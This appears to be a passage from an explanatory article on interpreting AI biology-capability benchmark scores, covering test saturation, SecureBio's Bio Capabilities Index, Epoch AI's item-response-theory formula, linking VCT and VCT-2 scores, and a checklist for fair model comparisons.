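A test can also saturate well below 100%. Sol scored 48.0% on TroubleshootingBench, slightly less than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI suggested that the test may be saturated. Some of the remaining marks may be out of reach if questions leave out necessary information or the answer key is wrong. The two models may instead be about equally good at troubleshooting, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

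One way to check whether a test still measures progress is to see whether gains on it go together with gains on other tests. OpenAI did this for its health tests. GPT-5 scored 57.7% on HealthBench, after an adjustment for answer length, and Sol scored 57.0%, which looks like no progress over several generations. On HealthBench Professional, a test of tasks for clinicians, the score rose from 46.2% to 60.5%. OpenAI found that gains on the professional test were much better at predicting gains on its other held-out tests, and it believes HealthBench scores are close to a limit set by noise. An evaluator could do the same for biology by checking whether models that improve on the VCT also do better on new troubleshooting questions.

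The VCT doesn't look saturated yet, since Astra scored 4.3 points higher than Sol in SecureBio's testing.

Test designers have to choose between precision and range. *A benchmark is a sensor*, an essay on what test scores can detect, explains that a test with questions of similar difficulty can separate models of about that level very well, but measures much weaker or stronger ones poorly. A test with questions of widely varying difficulty covers a larger range, but it has fewer questions at each level, so its results are noisier. More questions help in both cases. WCB has only 96 questions, and expert questions are expensive to write, so it can't easily have both precision and range.

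### The Bio Capabilities Index

SecureBio's public dashboard avoids several of these problems because SecureBio runs every model through the same process. The dashboard covers over a dozen measures, including safeguards, and SecureBio expects it to show when a test has become saturated. Its Bio Capabilities Index combines scores from different tests into one number for each model.

The index uses the same method as the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI ability from the research organisation Epoch AI. Like RAND's study of biology tasks, the method draws on item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper on which Epoch AI's index is based, places the ability of models and the difficulty of tests on a single scale.

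Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score that a model can expect on a test:

score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α is the slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the test's difficulty. In Epoch's example of two tests with the same difficulty, a model needs to gain about 35 points of capability to raise its expected score from 20% to 80% on the test with the shallower slope, but only about 13 points on the steeper one.

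In an invented example, two biology tests both have a slope of 0.1, but test B is harder than test A:

| | Test A (difficulty 140) | Test B (difficulty 155) |
|---|---|---|
| Older model (capability 150) | 73% | 38% |
| Newer model (capability 160) | 88% | 62% |

The newer model is ten points more capable, which raises its score by 15 points on test A and 24 points on test B. The gain is smaller on test A because both models' capability is already well above that test's difficulty.

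Suppose the older model took only test A and scored 73%, while the newer one took only test B and scored 62%. The newer model would look worse, but the index, which adjusts for test B's greater difficulty, would still place it ten points higher. Estimating the tests' difficulty requires enough other models to have taken both. If none had, nobody could tell whether test B was hard or the models that took it were weak.

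A computer estimates every C, D and α together from a table of scores. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% provide little information about the model's ability. It reports a 90% interval for each model, which is more useful than a single number when two models' estimates are close.

Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and all other values on its index are relative to these two models. Epoch AI says in its *FAQ* that it may revise these reference points as it adds models and tests. New scores can also change a test's estimated difficulty, which changes the values of models that took the test earlier. Two index values are therefore comparable only if they come from the same edition of the index. SecureBio doesn't say in its announcement which models it uses as reference points, so 150 may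 not mean the same on both indexes.

A single number also hides differences between skills. An index that averaged Astra's lower WCB score with its much higher ReproBAIT score might show little change from Sol, but someone using the models to rebuild a biological tool would notice a large difference. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low even if it is very capable in its own field.

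*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* tries to solve this problem by estimating four abilities for each model instead of one. Its main argument against a single scale is that some tests are trivial for people and hard for AI models, so no single difficulty value can be right for both. This matters for biology because people often want to compare models with experts. A biologist may easily notice that cells look unhealthy but struggle to write a Python script, while the reverse may be true of a model.

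SecureBio's index could also overstate the biology ability of a model that is unusually good at one test format. The VCT, the MBCT and the HPCT come from the same organisation and use the same all-or-nothing format, so such a model would gain on all three. The index would count these gains as three separate pieces of evidence for greater ability in biology. Refusals could also lower a model's index value if SecureBio counts them as failures, but its announcement doesn't say whether it does.

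The index is useful for following the general trend over several years, especially as old tests become saturated and new ones replace them. It is much less useful for deciding whether a new model is more dangerous than its predecessor, because a large gain on one dangerous skill could be lost in the average. Scores on the individual tests matter more for that comparison.

### The VCT's successor

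The VCT will soon need this kind of link between old and new scores. In the note published with Donoughe's article, Mueller writes that the test's successor, VCT-2, is "soon to be released". SecureBio does not appear to have released it publicly as of early October 2026, but Reflection had already tested its own model on a second edition called VCT-V2, which is presumably an early or licensed version of VCT-2.

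SecureBio does not appear to have published a way to convert scores between the original VCT and VCT-2. Without one, a model's first VCT-2 score will be hard to interpret. If a new model scores 48% on VCT-2 and its predecessor scored 54% on the original, the new model could be worse, or the new questions could be harder.

SecureBio could connect the two scales by running several models of different strengths on both editions. If one model scores 44% on the old test and 33% on the new one, and another scores 54% and 42%, a later model that scores 48% on the new test is probably better than either. The models need to vary in strength because the gap between the editions may not be constant. In this example it is 11 points for the weaker model and 12 for the stronger one, and it could be much larger or smaller for a model that scores 80%.

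Keeping some of the old questions in the new edition would provide a second way to compare scores between the two editions. If models did about as well on these as before, a drop in the total score would have to come from the new questions. But the old questions have been in use since 2025 and are more likely to have leaked, so SecureBio would first have to check them against a holdout set.

The link should also cover the human experts' scores. The 22.1% average and OpenAI's 31% threshold come from virologists who answered the original questions and might have scored differently on new ones. SecureBio could give VCT-2 to a new group of virologists, preferably larger than the original group of 36. Until it does, a developer that uses VCT-2 shouldn't keep the old threshold.

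### How to make a sound comparison

An evaluator who wants to know how much a new model has improved should do the following:

1. Test the older model again at the same time as the new one, with the same questions, grader, harness and reasoning setting. Give the exact version of each. If the older model's score has changed since the last report, publish both figures and explain the difference. One sentence of this kind would have solved the WCB puzzle.
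2. If the harness or the reasoning setting has to differ, also report a result with the same set-up for both models. Choose the main configuration before seeing the scores, so that the new model doesn't gain from having more chances at a good result.
3. Report raw and refusal-corrected scores for both models, with the refusal rates. Add a score for only the questions that both models answered.
4. Give the number of questions that only the new model got right and the number that only the older one did, with a margin of error for the difference that takes the choice of questions into account. On WCB, the calculation should treat questions from the same scenario as a group.
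5. Report how both models did on the shared questions and on the holdout set, and how many questions each contains.
6. When a new edition of a test comes out, run at least a few older models on both editions before retiring the old one.

Evaluators can't always rerun the older model, because its developer may have withdrawn it or stopped offering a railfree version. They should therefore keep the complete answers from every test, stored as securely as the questions. If SecureBio later changes the grader for WCB, it can regrade the old answers with the new grader to see how much of a gain comes from the change in grading. Evaluators can't use saved answers to tell how an older model would have done in a new harness or on new questions. If either has changed and they can't run the older model, they should report the two scores separately, without a figure for the gain.
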